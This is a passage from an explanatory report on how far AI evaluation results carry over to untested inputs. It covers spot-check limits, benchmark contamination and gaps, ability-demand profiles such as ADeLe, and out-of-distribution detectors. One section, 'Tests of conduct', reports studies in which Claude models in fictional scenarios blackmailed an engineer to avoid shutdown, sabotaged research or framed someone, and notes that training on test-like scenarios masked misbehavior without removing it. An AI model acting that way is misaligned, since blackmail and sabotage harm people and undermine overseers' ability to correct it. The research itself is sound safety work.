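Their proof uses inputs that are strings of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ of them. A tester may choose T inputs, adapting the choice to earlier answers, and must then estimate how many of the 2ⁿ inputs the model gets wrong, to within M. If

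T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ/4,

no procedure can do this with a success rate of at least two thirds for every model. To see why, compare a perfect model with one that fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. At least three times out of four, the tests miss the block completely, and the two models give the same answers. Whatever number the tester then reports is wrong by more than M for one of them. If each model is equally likely, the tester fails at least 3/8 of the time.

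Limiting the model's complexity doesn't help much. The faulty model needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in its block, so even a small circuit can contain such a flaw. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including the type used in language models, but have not proved them.

The same argument applies to adding two ten-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such sums, and a million correct answers could easily miss a block of 20 trillion that the model always gets wrong. That block is one four-millionth of the family, so the average error rate would be tiny. The block hardly matters to a company whose sums are spread evenly over the whole family, but it matters a great deal if the company's account numbers all fall inside it, if someone is searching for failures, or if a single error would be a disaster.

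To get past this result, the tester needs a reason to believe that if the model is wrong anywhere, it is wrong on many inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose the tester knows that a model computes some parity function. If it were the wrong one, the model would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of answering 20 random inputs correctly. Knowing that the model computes a parity function therefore lets the tester draw a conclusion about all other inputs from those 20 tests.

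Nobody can make such an assumption about a language model that adds numbers without running a program. But if the model writes a short program and the company uses it for every sum, a person can read the program or prove it correct. A weaker assumption is that errors increase gradually as inputs become more demanding, so that good results on short and long inputs are also evidence of competence at the lengths in between. That is often reasonable, although accuracy on the grammar task in RELIC fell sharply over a fairly narrow range of lengths. Wu and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions with the result, which lets readers test any they doubt.

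### Test questions with near-copies in the training data

A published benchmark may support a narrower claim than its name suggests if the model trained on very similar questions. Developers try to remove test questions from training data, but their filters mostly look for matching wording, so they can miss reworded versions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of test questions. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even though the wording differs. They had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems, which come from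 programming competitions. The judge missed some duplicates that the researchers had identified by hand, so the true share for CodeForces is probably higher.

Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of them for CodeForces, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half without duplicates. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions therefore doesn't prevent this kind of inflation. Accuracy on another set of detective stories stayed at about 28%, but that is close to what guessing would give, so it is only weak evidence that the improvement was confined to MuSR.

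They then tried a more realistic amount, with four duplicates of each chosen problem in 10,000 training examples. The duplicates made up 5% of the examples, which is a lot for one benchmark. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap came from the clean model getting worse during training.

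The results also varied between benchmarks. Rewritten versions of logic puzzles barely helped, and some lowered the score. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something more general in that case.

A contaminated score can still be accurate for someone whose tasks closely resemble the benchmark, because the model can solve those problems. But it isn't good evidence about other problems that need the same general skill. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If only the main score rises after training, the gain is probably narrow. A company can also write tests from its own unpublished records, which are much less likely to have near-copies in the training data.

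### What benchmarks leave out

Even an uncontaminated benchmark may contain few questions of the kind a user cares about. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic way to look for such omissions. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features, most of which respond to a recognizable concept. Another program writes a short description of each feature. The researchers then run a benchmark's questions through the model and measure how strongly each feature responds. If a feature hardly responds to any question, they count its concept as missing from the benchmark.

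They applied this to ten benchmarks covering facts, math, reasoning, ethics and bias, using Llama 3.1 8B. About 1% of the concepts, 314 in total, were missing from all ten. These included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and several about an assistant explaining its limits or why it needs more information. A company that wants a model to ask for missing dates instead of guessing them would therefore learn little from these ten scores.

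Individual benchmarks omit far more. All but one lacked at least 30% of the concepts, though many of the missing concepts are irrelevant to the benchmark's subject, as football is to a math test. The omissions that matter are those within the subject. SWE-Bench, which tests programming on real software projects, has very little about compilers or computer security, and none of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has gaps in history, including the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

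The method can't find a concept that the model doesn't represent, and the descriptions of features are approximate. It also doesn't control for difficulty, so a low score on a concept may just mean that it appears in hard questions. A simpler check for a particular use, which needs no access to activations, is to sort 200 real requests into kinds and count the benchmark questions of each kind. If a kind has no questions, the benchmark doesn't test it, however high the total score.

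### The same data with a different question

Defining a task family by its subject or source, such as "questions about our customer records", is risky. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows how risky, using 316 tasks made from 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and transportation. Each row in a dataset describes one case, often a person. The model saw some of the columns and had to predict another, without any examples. Tasks made from the same dataset differed in which column the model had to predict.

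GPT-4o-mini's median AUROC on the datasets' standard prediction tasks was 0.72. In many datasets, it scored above 0.9 when predicting one column and below 0.5, worse than guessing, when predicting another. Of the variation in its scores, 81% was between columns of the same dataset rather than between datasets. So an insurer that finds a model good at predicting which customers own a home has learned little about whether it can predict which ones will cancel.

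Some columns are harder to predict from the available information. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided each score by the score of a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers. The share of variation that lay between datasets then rose to 53%, so GPT-4o-mini seems to be better at some subjects than others. But someone deciding whether to use its predictions needs to know how accurate they are, whatever causes the errors.

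The researchers also tried to predict performance on a dataset's main task from the average score on its other columns, but this worked poorly for all four models. The spread of a model's predictions was a better guide. GPT-4o-mini averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation of its predicted probabilities was at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 on all tasks. A model that gives almost everyone the same probability may be unsuitable for the task, and this can be checked without knowing the correct answers. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and the performance of newer ones may vary less from question to question, but a tested range should always specify the question as well as the data.

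### Tests of conduct

Developers also test how models behave, for example whether a model will deceive someone to reach its goal. These tests have the same limits, which may matter even more here because the situations in which bad behavior would do the most harm may be rare and unlike the tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, Claude models acting on their own sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, and the average rate of misbehavior on the three tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about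 1%.

Training on scenarios similar to these tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The training made the tests less useful for detecting misbehavior but did little to reduce misbehavior in general, so someone who saw only the tests would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

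Improvement on a test is more convincing evidence that a model's competence extends to other inputs when the training data did not resemble the test. In one dataset that looked much less like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude has no decision of its own to make. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests, and the model trained on the advice did best in the audit's overall category for misbehavior.

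The audits also cover a limited number of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues stress that a score of 0% on their blackmail and sabotage tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. A claim that a model does not do something should include a rate, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose for dangerous abilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*. They would test statistically whether the true rate is below a chosen threshold. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks, good behavior in 300 independent scenarios supports the claim that the model misbehaves in less than about 1% of scenarios of that kind. Anyone who reports this should also say whether the developer trained the model on similar scenarios.

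### An example of a tested-range statement

The late-fee company could write its statement like this:

> This statement covers emails in English in which a customer asks about the late fee on one to eight invoices and gives exact dates. It applies to the provider's model version of November 3, 2026, with our standard instructions and a calculator. An answer is correct if the total fee matches our spreadsheet to the cent.
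>
> We drew the test emails at random from those we received between June and October 2026. None of them were public. For emails about one invoice, the model got 0 of 300 wrong (95% interval: 0% to 1.2%). For emails about two to eight invoices, it got 1 of 500 wrong (0.0% to 1.1%). Our limit is 2% for each kind. We assume that future emails of each kind will resemble the ones we tested.
>
> The statement excludes:
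>
> - emails with vague dates, because the model got 24 of 300 wrong
> - emails that dispute an invoice, because we have tested only 20
> - emails with more than eight invoices, in other languages or with attachments, because we have tested none
> - emails written to trick the model into lowering a fee, because a random sample says little about deliberate attacks
> - all emails after a change to the model, the instructions or the fee rules, until we repeat the tests

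## Predicting success on a new input from its demands

A tested-range statement covers only the kinds of input that someone has tested. For a new kind of input, one can consider what it requires rather than what it resembles. A question about a lease and a question about a chess tournament may share few words, yet both may require applying six conditions in the right order. If a model often fails at this in one subject, that is a reason to expect failures in the other.

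### Ability and difficulty on one scale

People who design exams make such predictions with item response theory, which puts a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (a − d))).

Here a is the ability, d is the difficulty, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. When difficulty equals ability, that chance is 50%. If a model has an ability of 4 and the slope is 1, its chance of success on a question of difficulty 2 is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

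| Difficulty | Chance with ability 4, slope 1 | Chance with ability 4, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 12% |
| 6 | 12% | 2% |

A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails half the time on inputs of difficulty 4. The late-fee company, which tolerates errors in 2% of emails, needs a 98% chance of success, so ability must exceed difficulty by ln(0.98/0.02)/s, where s is the slope. That is 3.9 levels with a slope of 1 and 1.9 with a slope of 2. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model with no ability still has a 25% chance of success, so the curve levels off at 25% instead of zero.

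To use the curve, one has to know how difficult the question is. Examiners usually estimate difficulty from how many people got the question right, and AI researchers do the same with models. This method doesn't work for a question that no person or model has attempted.

### How ADeLe rates questions and models

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) estimate difficulty from the text of the question instead. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 rubrics, each a written scale for one demand that runs from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and picking out relevant information. Five cover knowledge of broad areas. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would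 need to answer it. Ten easy additions, for example, take longer than one and offer more chances to make a mistake, but they don't require harder arithmetic.

The researchers wanted each level to be about ten times as demanding as the one below. Roughly one person in 100 should be able to answer a level-3 question, and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. They set the levels by rule of thumb and have not calibrated them against real people's results.

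They applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law exams, chemistry problems, olympiad mathematics and puzzles about dates. GPT-4o rated every question on every rubric, producing 289,944 ratings. Fifteen models, none newer than early 2025, then answered the questions.

To measure a model's ability on one demand, the researchers group the questions by their level on it. They leave out any question rated higher on another demand, because the model might fail it because of that other demand. They then calculate the share of correct answers at each level, fit a logistic curve, and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. For knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions, of which Llama 3.1 405B got 62% right, and its ability was 4.3. Adding enough copies of the level-5 questions would lower the model's accuracy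 below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

The 18 abilities form the model's profile. In these profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic, at picking out relevant information and, less predictably, at working out what people think and want.

Zhou and colleagues predict each model's success with a separate random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 ratings and the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. Because it runs outside the model, it can do this before the model receives the question. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier predictor of this type, a small language model that rejected in advance nearly half of the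 inputs a larger model would have failed on. Training the random forest takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. Rating a new question takes longer because GPT-4o has to apply each of the 18 rubrics separately, and for a short question this may cost more than getting the answer.

### How well the predictions work

The researchers tested the predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks, and finally whole benchmarks, that they had left out of its training. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. The AUROC is an average over the 15 models that gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

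| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The demand-based predictor was compared with two predictors that work from the question's wording. One is a random forest that receives an average of numerical representations of the question's words, so its predictions depend only on what the question resembles. The other is a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, which took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model did as well as the demand-based predictor. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.79 and the random forest's was 0.74. On new benchmarks, both lost much more accuracy than the demand-based predictor did. Demands therefore seem to predict success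 on new material better than wording does, although the demand-based predictor's lead over the fine-tuned model on new tasks is only 0.02.

An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for choosing which of several models should get a question, but it is too low to establish that a model is reliable by a strict standard. The typical calibration error on new benchmarks is 4 points, twice the late-fee company's tolerance of 2%, so a predicted success rate of 98% would not show that an untested kind of email is safe, though it would be a reason to test that kind next.

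Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to come from the AUROC of 0.882 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right.

Simpler ratings retain much of this predictive power. With only three properties of a question (how unusual it is, how long it takes and how easy its answer is to guess), Zhou and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Using only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, they got 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new benchmarks, where the full set of demands was only about 0.05 better. Someone who can't set up the whole system could have a model rate each input's difficulty and record the error rate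 at each rating.

### An input that needs more reasoning than the model has

The 18 ratings also indicate why a model will fail. In an example from a 2025 version of Zhou and colleagues' paper, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, and its strength in the third won't make up for that.

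For a fuller example, suppose an employer asks a model which of 40 shift schedules satisfies eight legal rules about rest periods and working hours. The question gets a 3 for knowledge of applied sciences, which includes law in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website. It gets a 5 for logical reasoning. The model's abilities are the other way round, 5 for the knowledge and 3 for the reasoning. With a slope of 1, the chances of meeting each demand are:

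knowledge: 1 / (1 + exp(−(5 − 3))) = 88%

reasoning: 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 5))) = 12%

The model needs both the legal knowledge and the reasoning ability to succeed. If we treat the two as independent and ignore the other demands, which the model easily exceeds, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. Judging by the profile, having the model write a program that checks every schedule against the rules might help, but pasting the text of the law into the prompt probably wouldn't, because the model already knows enough law. If the employer asks only whether one worker's shift is too long, the reasoning demand might fall to 1, and the chance of success would rise to 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78%.

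The way of combining the demands makes a big difference. Zhou and colleagues tested a formula that requires no training beyond the profile:

S = [ ( σ(a₁ − d₁)ʳ + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)ʳ + ((100 − U)/100)ʳ ) / 19 ]^(1/r).

Here σ is the logistic curve with a slope of 1, and U is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing. The exponent r controls how much a single low value pulls down the average, and of the three values tested, 0.25 ranked questions best. Suppose nobody could guess the right schedule, so U is 100, and the model exceeds each of the other 16 demands by four levels. The formula then gives 72% for the schedule question and 78% for the easier one about a single shift. This order is correct, but one serious shortfall among 18 demands hardly changes the result. The formula's average AUROC is 0.76, so it can help rank questions, but its output should not be treated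 as a probability.

Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain scores that seem to contradict each other. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, though both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0, while the hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4, and sometimes 5. The model also scored slightly lower on the science questions in GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy half of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning but much more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

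A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to what it tests. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but by the researchers' criteria, the only demand it measured well was finding details in a text. A hospital that chose a model by its MedCalcBench score might mostly be selecting for that skill.

### Estimating ability from tests that have become too easy

A profile requires questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Once several models answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is saturated, and its scores no longer show which of them is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether the transcripts of the correct answers can still show this.

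The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. For each model released in the next half-year, they kept only the transcripts of its correct answers, which included its reasoning and tool use. They used these transcripts to try to predict the new model's ability on harder questions. In the most successful method, a language model judged which of two transcripts showed more capability, with older models of known ability as reference points.

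For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model had the average ability of the previous half-year's models. The square root of 0.26 is about 0.5, so the estimates were typically off by about half a unit. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, that error turns a true 50% chance of success into a prediction of 38% or 62%. Scoring each transcript on its own, or measuring features such as its length, was not reliably better than assuming average ability.

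The method worked best in coding, where its error was 0.14 versus 2.14 for the simple assumption, and in cybersecurity, where it was 0.26 versus 1.39. Its error was also lower in mathematics and science, but not significantly so in the statistical sense. In repeat tests on earlier half-years in these two subjects, the method failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten cases.

The method did worst in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. In mathematics, its error was 0.24 for three conventional models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With a slope of 1, it would have predicted a 50% success rate on questions that these reasoning models got right about 90% of the time or more. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only halved the error. So the method can fail when a new kind of model appears, which is also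 when old test results are least informative.

Another difficulty is that many providers don't show their models' reasoning. Without it, the error roughly tripled or more in coding, cybersecurity and science. The comparisons still beat the simple assumption for all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with an accurate estimate of a model's coding ability, predicting whether it will succeed at a particular task requires knowing how difficult the task is.

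### Where demand ratings go wrong

The predictions depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which are mostly similar to people's. Five of the researchers rated samples of 50 questions per rubric and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. Some of its ratings were still far off, such as the 4 it gave "What are the results of fertilization?" for knowledge of applied sciences. The researchers gave that question a 0, perhaps because they considered it biology. The predictions were worse when a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the rating, with an AUROC of 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks.

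A more basic limit is that the predictor can't distinguish between two inputs with the same ratings. Near-identical questions, such as the variants in Humanity's First Exam or the versions of the Alice problem, should get nearly the same ratings, even though a model may solve one and fail another. Models can also fail inputs with low demands, since some of the fitted curves start well below 100% success, especially for weak models. Comparing an input with earlier ones whose results are known might catch some of these failures, as might probing the model's activations.

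The rubrics also leave out images and navigation, and they describe only the question. A Brainfuck problem gets the same ratings whether or not the model can run code, although the ability to run code made a very large difference for GPT-5.4. A profile is therefore valid only for the tools and settings used to measure it.

Success may also be harder to predict on everyday inputs than on these benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 questions and removed those that GPT-4o rated as badly ambiguous or subjective, or as having a wrong reference answer. They then removed about 12% of the rest because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. This made the measurements cleaner, but a model that handles a company's email will still receive ambiguous messages.

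Finally, profiles become less useful as models improve. The collection has few questions at level 5 or above, and the best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of all questions right. o1's estimated abilities above 5 are therefore extrapolations, and its failures are harder to predict. In a version of the experiment with ratings by DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC for o1 fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.67 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The leading models of late 2026 would probably make too few errors on these questions for a predictor to learn much.

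A new model needs a new profile, but the questions don't need to be rated again. A shorter set of 6,179 questions also gave similar profiles at lower cost. The late-fee company could similarly rate its own graded emails for a few demands that matter in its work, such as the number of invoices, the vagueness of the dates and the number of exceptions in the contract, and fit a logistic curve to the results. When the provider updates the model, the company would have to run and grade the emails again, but it could reuse the ratings.

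## Detecting inputs unlike the ones already tested

The late-fee company's tested-range statement excludes only the kinds of email that the company thought of. Next month's mail may include others, such as an email about a fee on an invoice in two currencies. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch these before the model answers, by measuring how much each new email differs from earlier ones.

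### Turning unfamiliarity into a number

Most detectors need a reference set, a way to turn each text into a vector, a distance measure and a threshold. The company's reference set could be the emails it has already tested. A model called an encoder turns each email into a vector of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. The detector computes how far a new email's embedding is from those of the reference emails and flags the email if the distance exceeds the threshold.

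A common rule sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The company could keep 200 tested emails out of the reference set, measure their distances and set the threshold so that 190 of them fall below it. It can't use the reference emails, because each one's nearest neighbor would be itself, at distance zero. The rule flags about 5% of ordinary mail, so if unusual emails are rare, most flagged emails may be ordinary.

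### Perplexity as a detector

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and computing it requires neither a reference set nor an encoder. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how unfamiliar a statement was to a model, because most training data is secret. For OLMo models, whose data is public, the paper confirmed that a statement's perplexity correlates strongly with how often its phrases occur in the training data.

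The team then altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, scrambling the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple, unaltered statements, three methods that use Llama 3.1 8B to tell true from false all had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the average perplexity of the altered statements rose. But each result is an average over a set of statements, so it doesn't show that perplexity can identify the individual inputs a model will get wrong.

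Perplexity has a worse record with individual inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested a model trained to summarize BBC articles on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. Yet the perplexity of the model's summaries separated the new articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of only 0.424, where guessing would give 0.5, because perplexity tended to be lower for summaries of the unfamiliar articles. On chats and forum posts, which look much less like news, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.91.

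Results for perplexity can also change from one model to the next. Ren and colleagues trained a translation model on a standard English–French collection and got an AUROC of 0.34 when they used perplexity to detect texts about information technology. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.91 on the same kind of text, using a similar model trained on the same collection for far fewer steps.

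Perplexity is more useful for judging quality on familiar inputs. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), saved copies of a model nearly always scored better on data like the training data when their perplexity was lower (correlation −0.94). On a different kind of data, the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

### Nearest neighbors and Mahalanobis distance

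The simplest distance is the one to the nearest reference input, or the average over the nearest few. Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far an input lies from the center of the reference set, in view of how widely the set spreads in each direction:

distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

Here x is the new input's vector, μ is the mean of the reference vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and the reference set has four emails, at (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The mean is (0, 0). The variance is (16 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4 = 8 in the first direction and (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 in the second, and the two directions are uncorrelated. For a new email A at (6, 0) and another, B, at (0, 3), the Mahalanobis distances are

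A: √(6²/8 + 0²/0.5) = 2.1

B: √(0²/8 + 3²/0.5) = 4.2.

| Measure | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the mean | 6 | 3 |
| Distance to the nearest reference email | 2 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Distance to the nearest reference email after rescaling | 0.7 | 2.8 |

A is farther from the mean than B, but in a direction in which the reference emails vary a lot, perhaps their length. B is unusual in a direction in which they hardly vary. The last row gives the nearest-neighbor result after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that this method also accounts for how much the emails vary along each coordinate.

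Accounting for spread can greatly improve detection on real text. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the mean of the safe texts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for spread, reached 0.944.

Mahalanobis distance works badly when the reference set forms several separate clusters, because the mean may fall in the empty space between them. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) reports this problem with program code, which varies by project and by type of flaw. The best nearest-neighbor score distinguished unfamiliar from familiar code with an AUROC of 0.739 after rescaling and 0.710 without it. A simplified Mahalanobis distance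 that ignored correlations reached only 0.547.

Some texts are far from almost everything, so they look unfamiliar in any comparison. To correct for this, Ren and colleagues took each text's squared Mahalanobis distance to the reference set and subtracted its squared distance to a broad sample of web pages. A positive result suggests that the text resembles general web text more than it resembles the reference set. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, this correction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828.

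### Why tested inputs make the better reference set

Comparing new inputs with the training data works for a small model with one narrow training set, but Hofmann and colleagues list several obstacles for large language models. The data is often proprietary, it is so broad that it is hard to find anything clearly outside it, and training in several phases makes it unclear which data should count as familiar. Even with full access, an input's closeness to the training data wouldn't show that the model answers it correctly.

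If the model failed on five of the 20 tested emails nearest to a new one, that is a warning, even though the new email looks familiar. The company should therefore keep the emails the model failed on in the reference set and label them as failures, so that the detector can show both how far away the nearest tested emails are and how the model did on them.

The reference set doesn't need to be large. Ganguly and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on most tests with 1,000 reference prompts, and the company already has 1,120 graded emails. The company also doesn't need access to the language model's internals, since a separate encoder can produce the vectors. Ievtushenko and colleagues used an encoder with 125 million parameters that scores a piece of code in less than five milliseconds. If the model's own embeddings are available, they can be used instead. Yang and colleagues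 report that a simple distance based on the angle between vectors works well for the LLaMA family.

### Two detectors from February 2026

Encoders commonly produce one vector per token and average the vectors, which can hide what is unusual about a text. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens. In familiar texts, one token's vector lies near (1, 1) and the other's near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the vectors lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

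Their detector, AP-OOD, learns weighted averages instead. Each one gives more weight to tokens that point in a particular direction, and the detector compares the result with the same weighted average over the whole reference set. It can learn the directions from familiar texts alone, though examples of unfamiliar ones improve it. The researchers tested it on a model that summarizes BBC articles and on one that translates from English to French. Here "missed" means the share of unfamiliar texts that a detector let through at a threshold that passes 95% of familiar ones:

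| Method | Summarization: AUROC | Missed | Translation: AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.64 | 63% | 0.72 | 77% |
| Nearest neighbors, input | 0.80 | 61% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.88 | 40% | 0.71 | 80% |
| AP-OOD, input | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 | 75% |

AP-OOD was a large improvement in summarization, where the best earlier method missed 28%. In translation, AP-OOD did best when it used the output vectors, but it still missed 70%. The translation inputs are single sentences, which differ less between sources than whole documents do. Legal text was especially hard to detect. In earlier experiments by Ren and colleagues, no method based on embeddings or perplexity exceeded an AUROC of 0.51 on it, probably because it shares so many words with the training data.

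Trust the Typical uses the same idea to block harmful prompts without any examples of them. Its reference set is about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions. Three encoders turn each new prompt into three vectors, and for each vector the detector computes four statistics about its neighbors, such as whether it lies within the neighborhood of any reference prompt. A statistical model of how these 12 numbers vary among safe prompts then scores the new one. The table shows the results for one of two versions. The last column gives the share of safe prompts that the detector would flag in order to catch 95% of the harmful ones:

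| Test set | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2% |
| AdvBench (direct requests for harmful help) | 0.96 | 17% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions on many subjects) | 0.61 | 88% |
| XSTest (harmful requests in everyday wording) | 0.58 | 88% |

The other version scored 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.68 on XSTest. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, the two versions had false alarm rates of 22% and 25%.

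The safe and harmful prompts in these tests came from different collections. OffensEval consists of tweets, while the reference set consists of instructions to an assistant, so part of the near-perfect score may come from distinguishing tweets from instructions. On XSTest, where harmful requests look like ordinary ones, the detector was not much better than chance. The results are good evidence that the detector can recognize text unlike its reference set, but weaker evidence that it can recognize harm.

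### Atypical features, uncertain labels and different sources

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. The goal of out-of-distribution detection is to determine whether an input comes from a different source than the reference data. A detector based on a classifier's features measures whether those features are atypical, and one based on its confidence measures whether the label is uncertain. These measurements often correctly indicate whether the source differs, but they aren't guaranteed to.

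One classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks was about 95% accurate on those classes, but its features barely distinguished dogs from them (AUROC 0.537). Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. In another experiment, confidence failed to flag unfamiliar inputs. A classifier of cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Conversely, classifiers were often unsure about familiar pictures that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct.

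Even when a network has learned a useful difference, Mahalanobis distance may not give it enough weight, because most of the network's features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar image. When Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for detecting one kind, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But keeping only those features worsened detection of other kinds, and nobody knows in advance which kind will appear.

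One could instead estimate how probable an input is under the reference distribution, as perplexity does for text. That isn't enough either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from another source are

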